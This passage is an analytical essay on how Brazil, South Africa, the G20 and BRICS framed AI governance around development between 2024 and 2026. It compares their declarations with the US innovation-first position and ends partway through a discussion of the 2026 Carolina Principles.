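# AI governance as a development question: Brazil, South Africa, the G20 and BRICS

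## How the G20 and BRICS work, and what Brazil put on the G20's AI agenda in 2024

AI governance means the laws, standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence (AI). The international texts are mostly non-binding. Between 2024 and 2026, Brazil, South Africa and the BRICS group of emerging economies argued that international AI governance should first help poorer countries gain access to AI, build their own capacity and share in making the rules. This position, the development framing, has two rivals. The innovation-first view, which the United States pressed as host of the G20 in 2026, is that governments should mainly speed the invention and adoption of technology, and regulate only what existing rules cannot handle. Advocates of frontier safety want international efforts to focus first on preventing severe harm from the most capable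 AI systems, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

Much of this argument took place in the G20 and BRICS, and how the two groups reach agreement explains a good deal about the wording of their texts.

### The two groups

The G20's members are the European Union, the African Union and nineteen countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Finance ministers began meeting in this format in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government joined them in 2008. The group has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The G20's *Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024) describes it as an "informal group" and says that it should stay one.

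A different G20 member holds the presidency each year. The host chooses the theme, chairs the meetings, circulates drafts, invites guest countries and commissions background reports from international organisations. These powers give it strong influence over what members discuss, but much less over what they agree to. The Digital Economy Working Group handles AI and reports to the "sherpas", the leaders' personal envoys. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025. In G20 Brasil's *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024), an article on the presidency's website, Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry said that Brazil wanted to use this sequence of developing-country hosts to bring a growth agenda to the G20.

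BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The first four held a leaders' summit in 2009 and invited South Africa the following year. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia joined in January 2025. Saudi Arabia was also invited, but its status remained unclear in 2025. The chair rotates, as in the G20, and Brazil held it in 2025, when BRICS leaders issued their own statement on AI governance. The most important difference between the two groups is their membership, since BRICS can adopt a text without the American and European agreement that the G20 needs.

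Both groups decide by consensus rather than by vote. A text becomes a declaration only if no member objects, so every delegation can veto any phrase, and negotiators get past objections by adding qualifiers or choosing softer verbs. If they fail, the host can publish a chair's statement on its own authority. Notes to one of the 2024 annexes list a declaration by the G20's digital ministers for 2021 but only chair's summaries for 2022 and 2023, when the war in Ukraine divided the members. Brazil got a full declaration in 2024, but the G20 lost consensus again in 2025.

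A declaration is a political commitment. No parliament ratifies it, no court enforces it, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024 is a treaty, and it was the first binding international agreement on AI, according to the legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). Declarations still affect later negotiations, because officials reuse the agreed phrases and a government that dislikes one has to work to remove it.

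### The language Brazil inherited

Brazil's negotiators started from three earlier texts. The oldest is the G20 AI Principles, which ministers adopted in 2019 under Japan's presidency and took from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under these non-binding principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values, and be transparent, robust and safe, and someone should be accountable for it.

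The other two are UN General Assembly resolutions, which are also non-binding. The United States led resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. Despite its American origin, a good deal of the resolution concerns development, including capacity-building, funding and technology transfer for poorer countries. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions it needs to use, develop and regulate AI.

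China then sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on that subject alone, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311, 2024). It was adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors and American support. The Assembly encouraged "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms" and asked states to consider linguistic diversity in developers' choice of training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Neither resolution covers military uses.

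The consensus hid some real disagreement. Lederer reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told reporters his government wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The clause that the UN General Assembly adopted is narrower, supporting a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. Another clause calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu connected this with a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, which he attacked at the same press conference, but the US could accept the phrase without accepting his interpretation.

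### Why inequality, and why AI

Brazil ran its presidency under the motto "Building a just world and a sustainable planet" and made inequality its central concern. The G20 leaders later explained in Rio that inequality within and among countries is at the root of most global problems, and that those problems make inequality worse. This focus led to three priorities: fighting hunger and poverty, pursuing sustainable development and climate action, and reforming global institutions. Digital policy came under social inclusion. People who cannot get online cannot use digital services or take part in the digital economy, so connecting them counted as a way to reduce poverty.

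The case for treating AI the same way appears most fully in the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which Brazil's science ministry wrote with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A country needs data, computing power, research and skilled people to benefit from AI, and a few large corporations and countries hold most of these. Their systems are used worldwide but often don't reflect their users' languages and cultures. The *Toolkit* argues that if nothing changes, existing inequalities will persist and developing countries will fall further behind. It also describes growing mistrust, as some governments are beginning to fear that others could cut them off from chips and other components.

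### What ministers agreed in Maceió

The G20's digital ministers met on 13 September 2024 in Maceió, in northeastern Brazil, after their delegates had negotiated for several days. Seven of the 27 paragraphs in their *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All* (2024) deal with AI.

In the central one, ministers noted "with concern" that AI could widen digital divides within and between countries. Elsewhere in the text, they recalled that a third of the world's population is still offline. As a remedy they called for joint research, capacity-building, and "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing, on mutually agreed terms". Their stated aim was an ambitious one, for developing countries to take part in developing AI as well as using it. They mentioned data, computing resources and open-source technology as means to that end.

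The Maceió text qualifies technology transfer, meaning the passing on of know-how, designs or licences, as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". The second phrase already leaves the owner free to set a price or refuse, and "voluntary" rules out compulsion again. A company could therefore decline to share anything and still act consistently with the text. The UN's capacity-building resolution includes only "on mutually agreed terms" in its clause on transfer.

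Ministers agreed that AI systems "should seek to reflect" the range of the world's languages, cultures, races and regions, using varied and representative datasets, so that they do not reinforce discrimination. The British government's copy of the G20 declaration omits this passage, apparently by mistake, skipping from paragraph 19 to paragraph 21. The German news site heise online described the passage in its report on the meeting, *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*.

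On regulation, ministers committed to approaches that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", a list that includes a term each camp favours. The AI chapter refers generally to safe AI and to mitigating risks, but the only specific dangers it names are widening divides and biased outcomes. In a separate chapter on disinformation, ministers wrote that AI used to personalise, moderate or generate content should be auditable and subject to human oversight.

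### The annexes, the Toolkit and their status

Brazil's presidency produced several AI documents, and ministers did not give them equal standing.

| Document | Content | What ministers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 4, on the resources a country needs to build and use AI | Findings and three broad recommendations | Welcomed it |
| Toolkit for AI readiness and capacity | Questionnaire, with results from 17 members and seven guest countries | Recorded that Brazil "presented" it |
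| Mapping report on AI in public services | Survey of 17 members and six guest countries | Recorded that it was "introduced" during Brazil's presidency |

None of these is a set of AI guidelines. The one annex with "Guidelines" in its title is voluntary and concerns internet connectivity. The remaining two cover digital identity and the integrity of online information. "Welcome" is also a fairly weak verb in G20 usage, whereas two months later the leaders "endorsed" a ministerial declaration on tax. The annexes' cover sheet is still headed "Draft Ministerial Declaration", though the final text refers to all four by number.

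The Toolkit adapts UNESCO's existing method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. Governments answer questions on six subjects (national strategy, infrastructure, research and education, law, society and culture, and the workforce), and the Toolkit adds figures from international bodies. Fifteen of the seventeen members that responded had a national AI strategy, and the other two were preparing one. The gaps were in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity. Governments described their own policies, and the Toolkit does not rank the countries, so the results are better evidence of stated policy than of a country's capabilities.

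The second report, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024), found that many governments already used chatbots, facial recognition and machine learning, but most had no body responsible for developing and monitoring a public-sector AI strategy. The United States and China answered the report's questionnaire, but India and South Africa are not listed as respondents.

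Annex 4 repeats much of the Toolkit, but the differences are instructive because delegates negotiated the annex, whereas the Toolkit was issued as a report of the presidency. The Toolkit lists "digital and AI autonomy" as one of Brazil's three core aims, meaning a nation's ability to regulate and decide its own digital future and to keep control of its infrastructure. This is close to what other governments call digital sovereignty. The annex changes the aim to "digital and AI empowerment". It also drops the complaint about concentrated markets and a few big corporations, and says instead that not all countries have access to key resources. It replaces "regulatory frameworks" with "agile innovation-friendly and forward-looking governance frameworks".

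Some of the idea survived in the annex, which still contains a line about improving countries' capacity to determine their own digital and AI future, and in the Toolkit, which uses the word "empowerment" in one recommendation. Neither document records who asked for the changes. But they all shift the emphasis from control over suppliers to help for those who lack resources, which is roughly what one would expect from a text that had to satisfy the governments of the countries where the largest suppliers are based.

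The United States, then under President Biden, and China both joined the consensus at Maceió, and heise online named them among the countries behind the text. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, publicly backed Brazil's initiative. Agreeing required little of the two powers, because both had accepted very similar language at the UN that spring and summer, and the AI chapter contains no sum of money, deadline or duty to share. Their agreement shows that in September 2024 Washington had no objection in principle to discussing AI as a development question, but it is poor evidence that either power meant to give anything up.

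### What the engagement groups wanted

Three days before the ministers met, four of the G20's engagement groups, the official channels for people outside government, published their own demands in the joint *São Luís Declaration* (2024). The C20, L20, T20 and W20 represent civil society, trade unions, think tanks and women's organisations respectively, and they hoped that shared recommendations would have more influence. Work on the declaration began at an event in the city of São Luís that Data Privacy Brasil helped to organise, according to its *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

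The groups' text and the ministers' both cite the divide between rich and poor countries and the need for representative data, and both call for capacity-building. The groups went further and asked for obligations that the ministers did not impose. They wanted mandatory disclosure of human rights impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, with external audits and access to data for qualified researchers. They also called on developers to report publicly what advanced models can and cannot do.

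The groups wanted intellectual property reform, arguing that trade secrets block access to data and make AI systems impossible to explain. Ministers instead promised policies consistent with existing intellectual property rights. The groups also asked for public funding through official development aid, but ministers named no source of funds in their AI paragraphs. The groups proposed a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel and based in the Global South, the loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Ministers said only that they looked forward to a report from the UN's advisory body on AI.

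The unions made the most concrete demands, calling for guaranteed collective bargaining and shorter working hours without a cut in pay. The Maceió chapter on AI contains nothing similar. Ministers "took note" of the engagement groups' efforts and named six of the groups, but did not name the labour group, which they included under "others".

The four groups only had to agree with one another. They faced no veto from Washington or Beijing and had no budgets to defend, so the difference between the two declarations shows what governments gave up to reach consensus.

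### What the leaders kept

The G20 leaders devoted three paragraphs of their declaration to AI when they met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November. They acknowledged growing digital divides, called for capacity-building for developing countries, and wanted both developed and developing countries to have a voice in discussions of international AI governance. They recognised a role for the United Nations "alongside other existing fora", a much weaker role than a central one. They also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", repeating a phrase from the 2023 New Delhi summit.

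The leaders' AI paragraphs omit much of the detail from Maceió, including joint AI research, computing resources, open-source technology, linguistic diversity, annex 4 and the Toolkit. Technology transfer appears only in a paragraph on research in general, again as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms".

Workers' interests received more support in Rio than in Maceió. The leaders encouraged companies to consult workers when they bring in digital technologies, and welcomed a decision by labour ministers to establish guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI at work. The Brazilian government presented this as a union proposal that had made it into the declaration. That description is broadly fair, but the leaders welcomed only a decision to write guidelines, and the declaration included none.

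They looked forward to discussions the following year, under South Africa's presidency, in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" on AI. The slash suggests they had not decided what kind of body it would be.

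## The case for development first: the BRICS leaders' statement of July 2025

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and hosted its summit in Rio de Janeiro, less than eight months after hosting the G20 summit there. On 6 July the leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI, the group's first on the subject at leaders' level. They didn't need consent from the United States or the European Union, and Brazil brought back several ideas that had dropped out of the G20 texts. The summit's main declaration lists the AI statement and a text on climate finance among the meeting's significant results (BRICS, 2025).

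The BRICS statement's guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", so they do not limit how members' armed forces use AI. The statement is no more binding than the G20 declarations, and it contains no budget, deadline or procedure for checking whether members follow it.

### The UN, sovereignty and the market

The BRICS leaders wanted AI governance to have "the United Nations at its core", with regional and multi-stakeholder bodies in "complementary roles". The G20 leaders had recognised a UN role only alongside other forums. The BRICS leaders wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs" because a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities and further weaken the legitimacy of global rules. They did not explain how, but a small foreign ministry can't send experts to a dozen forums at once.

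BRICS leaders also declared digital sovereignty and the right to development central to AI governance. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to set its own rules for technology and data and to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. The right to development comes from a 1986 UN declaration, which entitles all people to take part in economic and social development and to benefit from it. The leaders held that every country may write its own AI rules, build its own research capacity and "foster technological autonomy". G20 negotiators had dropped the word "autonomy" the year before.

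This is in some tension with the leaders' wish to avoid "regulatory fragmentation", because dozens of countries writing their own rules will produce it. Their answer was interoperable standards, meaning technical specifications that let systems built under different laws work together. Such standards help with file formats and testing methods, but they don't settle what happens when one country's law requires something that another's forbids.

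The leaders called for cooperation to widen access to "AI technology and critical components". They did not define the components, but advanced chips are the obvious example. In January 2025 the US government had issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI technology. Jiang Tianjiao (2026) recounts in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* that China, Russia and Iran fell into the most restricted tier, and virtually all the other BRICS members faced some restrictions. The US Commerce Department revoked the rule in May, two months before the Rio summit, but the rule had shown how quickly one government could limit what the others could buy.

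The statement is more cautious on intellectual property than its language on access might suggest. The leaders wanted copyright protection "against unauthorized AI use", with "fair remuneration mechanisms" so that developers would pay the people whose work they use. They also asked for transparency about the inputs and outputs of AI models. They mentioned technology transfer without the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", which the G20's ministers had attached to it at Maceió. But the BRICS leaders only listed it among the aims that a balanced approach should safeguard. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" returned in a BRICS text on industrial cooperation in May 2026.

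According to the statement, open-source technology, which anyone may inspect and modify, helps countries build their own capacity and lets outside researchers "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. The leaders favoured specialised open models that need few resources, which a country without vast data centres might be able to run. They wanted UN agencies involved in technical standards, and insisted that standards should not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. They also wanted developing countries to have secure access to good data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, exceptions wide enough to cover most of the data a government would want to withhold.

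### Work, education, environment and misuse

The leaders recognised that AI could create jobs but also displace workers and intensify their work. They called it imperative to safeguard workers' rights, particularly as digital platforms grow. They said heavy reliance on AI might affect how people think and make decisions, so they promised to train teachers and students to evaluate what AI systems produce. They said developers should reduce emissions, water use and electronic waste. The leaders looked to domestic measures and multilateral development banks for infrastructure, but the statement names no more specific source of funding.

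The statement is firmer on bias than the Maceió text, since the leaders wrote that developers must show "rigorous respect" for the world's diversity. They also asked for independent audits. To counter disinformation, they proposed media education, clear regulations and tools to flag false content quickly. They wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and AI systems to be designed so that operators can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation. They said countries should address both immediate and long-term risks, but "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which lets each government decide how much to do.

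The statement has only two sentences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", the leaders asked for ethical research and responsible deployment to speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could "exacerbate inequalities and create new forms of technological dependence".

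The prudence in the heading is thus mostly about who owns AGI and who profits from it. The passage does not mention loss of human control or propose any tests, thresholds or pauses. This fits the rest of the statement, where the main worry is dependence on a few suppliers. AGI would be the extreme case of that dependence. Whether this is an adequate response to AGI depends on what dangers the technology itself poses.

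### The argument behind the text

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil made the moral case at the summit. He told the other leaders that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's article on Brazil's BRICS website, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Lula was objecting to control of AI by both rich states and rich owners, and a policy that helped with one problem might not help with the other. For example, a national AI company in a developing country would reduce dependence on foreigners, but a millionaire could still own it.

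Jiang Qingquan, an economist at Xiamen University of Technology, argued in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily that discussions of AI governance have fixated on security risks and overlooked the development gap (*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules*, 2026). In his reading, the BRICS statement forces the world to consider how all countries can get and use AI "before discussing its regulation". The leaders called for access and risk management together, often in the same sentence, and did not put access first.

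The argument rests on three claims, which need separate tests because a person could accept one and reject the others.

One claim is that a few countries and companies hold most of the capability and will therefore take most of the benefit. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) made this claim in a joint statement, adding that the concentration is deepening the digital divide. It is hard to dispute that a few hold most of the capability, but China is one of them. Jiang Tianjiao cites Stanford University figures that put China's share of the world's AI patent filings in 2022 at 61.1%, against 20.9% for the United States and low shares for the other BRICS members. Patent counts are a crude measure of capability, but these figures suggest that it is also unevenly distributed within BRICS.

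How far concentration justifies public intervention also depends on what "access" means. The leaders claimed a right for all countries to "benefit from, develop, and use" AI, but developing AI costs far more than using it. A clinic can use a model that a foreign company built, while building a competitive one takes chips, electricity and specialists that most countries lack. If countries mainly need to use AI, the market might provide much of that access. The case for public intervention is stronger if a country needs to build or control its own systems.

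Supporters of the BRICS position also hold that rules made without most of the world's countries lack legitimacy. Jiang Tianjiao points to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which launched its own AI process in Hiroshima in May 2023. Jiang also cites a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found that the United States held at least half the voting rights in 11 of 39 international standards organisations. This is a good reason to give other countries a vote, but it is less useful for deciding which rules they should vote for, and governments can all be represented in a forum and still agree on very little. Jiang also overstates how rarely the United States and Europe raise capacity-building, since the UN resolution that Washington led in 2024 covered it at some length.

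The remaining claim, that poor countries can't regulate what they can't build or inspect, is partly wrong. Countries routinely regulate medicines and aircraft that they don't make, and Jiang himself describes how multinational companies apply the European Union's rules worldwide because they want to sell in its market. A regulator does need market power or allies, a legal right to information, and staff who can test a system. The claim is therefore much more convincing about inspection than about building, and the statement's provisions on audits, skills and open models address it directly.

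None of this supports waiting for access to AI before regulating it. AI-generated fraud and disinformation, two of the dangers the leaders listed, can reach a country that has no AI industry, and the skills needed to inspect AI are part of regulation. Jiang Qingquan's conclusion is more defensible as a claim that international meetings and money should prioritize capacity-building over new restrictions.

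### Does the text mainly serve China?

China had been making similar arguments for nearly two years when BRICS leaders met in Rio. According to Jiang Tianjiao, its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 emphasised the voice of developing countries and the role of the UN. An action plan on capacity-building followed in 2024. China also has its own reasons to like the BRICS text. It faces the tightest American controls on chips and has strong open-source models to offer. Each state's right to regulate as it sees fit protects Beijing from outside criticism, and the statement does not contain the words "human rights" or "surveillance".

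The statement may suit China, but that doesn't make it mainly China's work. Much of it continues Brazil's G20 agenda, including connectivity, diverse training data, workers' interests and the return of "autonomy". It also includes provisions on payment for copyright holders and independent audits. Jiang's summaries of the Chinese initiatives mention neither, although summaries this short are weak evidence of what the originals leave out. Both provisions would bind Chinese developers as much as American ones if governments ever enforced them.

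India had different priorities. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the group to give innovation "equal importance" with concerns about AI governance, according to PMO India's *PM participates in the 17th BRICS Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil*, the official account of his visit. This position leans partly towards the innovation-first view. Modi also asked for secure supply chains for critical minerals, which are used in electronics and batteries. China dominates the processing of many of these minerals, so a general principle against cutting off supplies could restrain Beijing as well as Washington.

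India then pursued its own agenda outside BRICS. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of global AI summits that Britain began in 2023. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that the benefits of AI should be shared fairly. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic joined Indian companies in voluntarily committing to publish anonymised data relevant to AI's effects on jobs and to improve the testing of AI in underrepresented languages. India's choice of these partners suggests that it was not concerned only with American dominance.

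The objection is therefore partly right about who benefits. No other member has an AI industry comparable to China's, so Chinese companies are well placed to supply whatever "access" the others want. But the objection is largely wrong about motives, because Brazil and India had their own reasons to sign.

### How far the members differ

Jiang Tianjiao's report, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the most detailed comparison of the BRICS members. It presents a Chinese institution's view, which shows in its omission of China from the comparisons of national aims, laws and ideas of sovereignty, although China's size is the largest single difference within the group.

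BRICS members differ so much in capacity that "capacity-building" can mean power lines in one and chip design in another. About 55% of Ethiopians had access to electricity in 2022, while access in the other members was nearly universal. Internet use ranged from 25% of the population in Ethiopia to almost everyone in the United Arab Emirates, with India at just over half. China came 11th in a 2024 innovation ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, and was the only middle-income economy in the top thirty.

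Dependence on Western technology also divides them, as does the meaning they give to sovereignty. The table follows Jiang's account.

| Member | Dealings with Western technology | Main emphasis in digital sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| India | Invites American cloud companies to build data centres in return for joint research and training | Its own computing power |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Obtain advanced American technology under strict security conditions | Energy and computing power together |
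| Brazil | Works with American and European companies while seeking alternatives | Rules on personal data and its movement abroad |
| South Africa | Keeps close research ties with the West but favours shared computing with developing countries | Citizens' rights and participation |
| Russia | Builds its own chips and cloud services because sanctions cut it off | Technological self-sufficiency |

These positions can divide members. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company, and the Biden administration required G42 to get rid of equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of new technology that "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". The UAE joined BRICS the same year. It got access to critical components through a deal with Washington, and one condition was doing less business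 with China, a fellow member.

The members' laws differ too. Brazil has a binding data protection law and a regulator to oversee it. India relies more on non-binding guidance and lets companies test new systems under supervision before it legislates. Iran has no comprehensive data protection law. Jiang concludes that the group still lacks effective arrangements for technical standards, data governance and cybersecurity, a year after the leaders asked for interoperable standards. A strong principle of sovereignty makes the lack of common rules easier to accept, because members can agree that each may keep its own.

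### From Rio to New Delhi

The most active BRICS body in this field, the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, predates the statement. President Xi Jinping announced it at the group's 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia. Xu Shan, an expert at the centre, told China Daily that it had held 55 events to match AI suppliers with customers and had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. These are the centre's own figures, and they don't show how many contracts followed, who the suppliers were or what the officials did afterwards. The centre trained fewer than two officials per country on average, which is useful for making contacts but small next to the shortages that the BRICS statement describes.

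BRICS members also signed an agreement on standards in Bengaluru, India, in July 2026. China Daily called it the group's first collective move into international AI standards and reported that it would help members act together in standard-setting bodies, but did not describe its terms. If members start voting together, the agreement could matter more than another declaration, because companies often follow technical standards even when no law requires it.

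Meanwhile, the group's political unity weakened. Foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 and could not agree on a joint statement because of the war in Iran, so India issued a text as chair, reproduced in *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). The text still described AI as an opportunity for growth and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, as reported in The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

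The leaders used very similar language in the New Delhi Declaration, which they adopted unanimously on 12 September. According to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), they called for better access to AI resources, trustworthy technology, energy-efficient systems and risk mitigation. They also committed to implementing the 2025 statement. The declaration repeated, almost unchanged, that statement's concerns about paying rights holders and about the misuse of cultural knowledge that datasets represent poorly. The leaders now wanted payment to respect the needs of developing countries, which gives poorer governments some room to argue for cheaper terms.

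Most of the additions concern particular sectors. The declaration covers AI in electricity grids, manufacturing, finance, health and education, and the leaders welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. They only "noted" a plan for a centre of excellence on smart grids. This is the kind of practical cooperation India had promised as chair, although much of it is sharing experience.

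In the *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), published by El Ciudadano, the leaders affirmed the UN's central role in the international system and asked for more people from developing countries in its senior posts. But they also congratulated India on its AI summit and acknowledged China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, so they evidently did not apply their 2025 warning against duplication to members' own forums outside the UN.

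At the summit, which Xi attended, Modi warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash, *BRICS Summit 2026*, 2026). In late October, members of BRICS parliaments meeting in New Delhi backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). China will chair the group in 2027 (People's Daily Online, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026), so the next leaders' text on AI will come from a summit hosted by China.

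## South Africa's 2025 G20 agenda and the American case for innovation first

South Africa took over the G20 presidency from Brazil in December 2024, becoming the first African country to hold it. It set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development and continued the Digital Economy Working Group. The two groups met in Cape Town on consecutive days at the end of September 2025, and neither produced a declaration.

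### What South Africa added

South Africa's agenda covered what goes into making AI as well as who has it, which had been Brazil's main concern. *RIA responds to G20 issue statements*, by Research ICT Africa, a think tank that advised the presidency on all its digital priorities, describes an agenda that covered AI's whole supply chain. This included exploited labour in mining, the workers who moderate content and label the images and text that models learn from, and the energy and water that data centres consume.

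The think tank contrasts this wider view with a "narrow" focus on privacy and security under earlier presidencies, which is unfair to Brazil, whose 2024 texts were largely about inequality. But the wider view strengthens the case for development. If African countries already supply minerals, labour and data for AI, they can claim a share of the returns, rather than only receive help with access as a form of aid to late customers.

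The presidency also added data governance, the rules on who may collect, share and use data, and on what terms. A model trained on little material in Zulu or Amharic will probably serve speakers of those languages badly. Whoever controls the data also decides whether to ask the people it came from for consent and whether to pay them. On this view, a country can't get fair AI by regulating finished products alone.

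The G20 task force's *Chair's Statement* (2025) of 30 September treats data governance as the basis of "responsible, trustworthy, equitable, inclusive, and sustainable AI". According to an annex, discussions encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, "including where they extract data value". The annex also raises the idea of regional pools of local-language data, which public-private partnerships might finance. This comes closer than anything in the G20's 2024 texts to asking companies for something in return for the value they extract, though it is still only encouragement.

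Much of the rest was familiar. The task force's chair welcomed both of the UN's 2024 resolutions on AI and repeated the Maceió declaration's list of approaches to regulation. The chair also affirmed each jurisdiction's right to develop and regulate AI, in accordance with international law.

The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), from the previous day, supported cooperation on computing facilities, open-source models and technology transfer, again "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms". It also backed tools for auditing how AI systems perform in real use, and efforts to reduce AI's effect on the environment.

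Neither statement mentions mining or data labelling, the most distinctive part of South Africa's agenda, even though the host issued both statements on its own authority.

### Two products, both voluntary

The African Union developed the AI for Africa Initiative with the South African presidency as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. It aims to provide access to computing power, train people to work with AI, and build representative datasets and infrastructure. The money and expertise are to come from voluntary contributions. The initiative was the presidency's most important project, but the task force's chair recorded that the meeting "acknowledged" it, which is weaker than endorsing it.

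The chair's statement doesn't specify a sum of money, a quantity of computing power or a deadline, so there is no target to measure the initiative against. It also doesn't define "access to computing power". A donor could pay for a data centre in Nairobi or hand out credits for an American or Chinese cloud service. Both would help a researcher who needs to train a model this year, but the credits would leave the country as dependent on foreign suppliers as before. The statement's wording fits the data centre better, since it calls for "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" and for investment that creates lasting value on the continent.

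The other product, UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility, can advise G20 members and other countries on writing AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest. The meeting "welcomed" it. Advice costs much less than chips, and it could help a ministry learn how to audit foreign systems. The chair's statement doesn't specify how many countries the facility will serve or who will pay for its staff.

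### Why there was only a chair's statement

Research ICT Africa wrote that key G20 members did not support the agenda, and that this resulted in "a collapsed compromise". It did not name those members. It is not a neutral source, because it had helped write the agenda and was disappointed, but it had what it called a "front row seat".

The statements look like declarations that were converted at a late stage, when delegates had evidently worked through most of the wording. Most sentences begin with "the meeting recognised" or "the meeting encouraged", which avoids committing any particular government. But several passages still use the "we" of a negotiated text, including the promise that "we will promote access to computing power in African countries". The digital economy text also still has a bracketed comment from the European Union about misnumbered annexes.

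This may also explain the omission of mining, since a chair who hopes to preserve what delegates have nearly agreed has reason not to restore what they took out. It is unclear which passages caused the breakdown. Much of the AI language repeats what every member had accepted at Maceió, so some governments either objected to the newer material or had changed their minds about the old.

On 22 November, the leaders at the Johannesburg summit adopted a declaration that included a section on AI. The declaration lacked full consensus because the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina declined to endorse the text.

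Other leaders made their own versions of the argument at the meeting. Lula called for sovereign control over critical minerals and AI, and wanted countries to discuss who owns the knowledge and added value that minerals generate (Verdélio, 2025). Modi asked for technology that is "human centric, global and open source" (PM India, 2025). The United States, which had stayed away from the meeting, then took over the G20 presidency.

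### The case for innovation first

In February 2026, before Washington's first G20 technology meeting, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He proposed national sovereignty over AI and economic opportunity instead.

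On 1 and 2 September, Kratsios and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on a statement with six "pillars" and on two companion texts. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains most of the reasoning.

Its premise is that governments face the same problems with different technologies: attracting investment, making rules predictable and earning public trust. They can therefore learn from how older technologies developed instead of starting over with AI. In prepared remarks reported by GDN Online, Kratsios said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

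So governments should start with the regulators they already have. A medicines agency knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like and can take a product off the market, whereas a new AI agency would have to learn medicine, aviation and banking at once. Ministers therefore agreed to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to keep new regulation for gaps that those rules can't cover. Kratsios's example of such a gap was drone delivery (IANS, 2026), because aviation rules weren't designed for large numbers of small unmanned aircraft.

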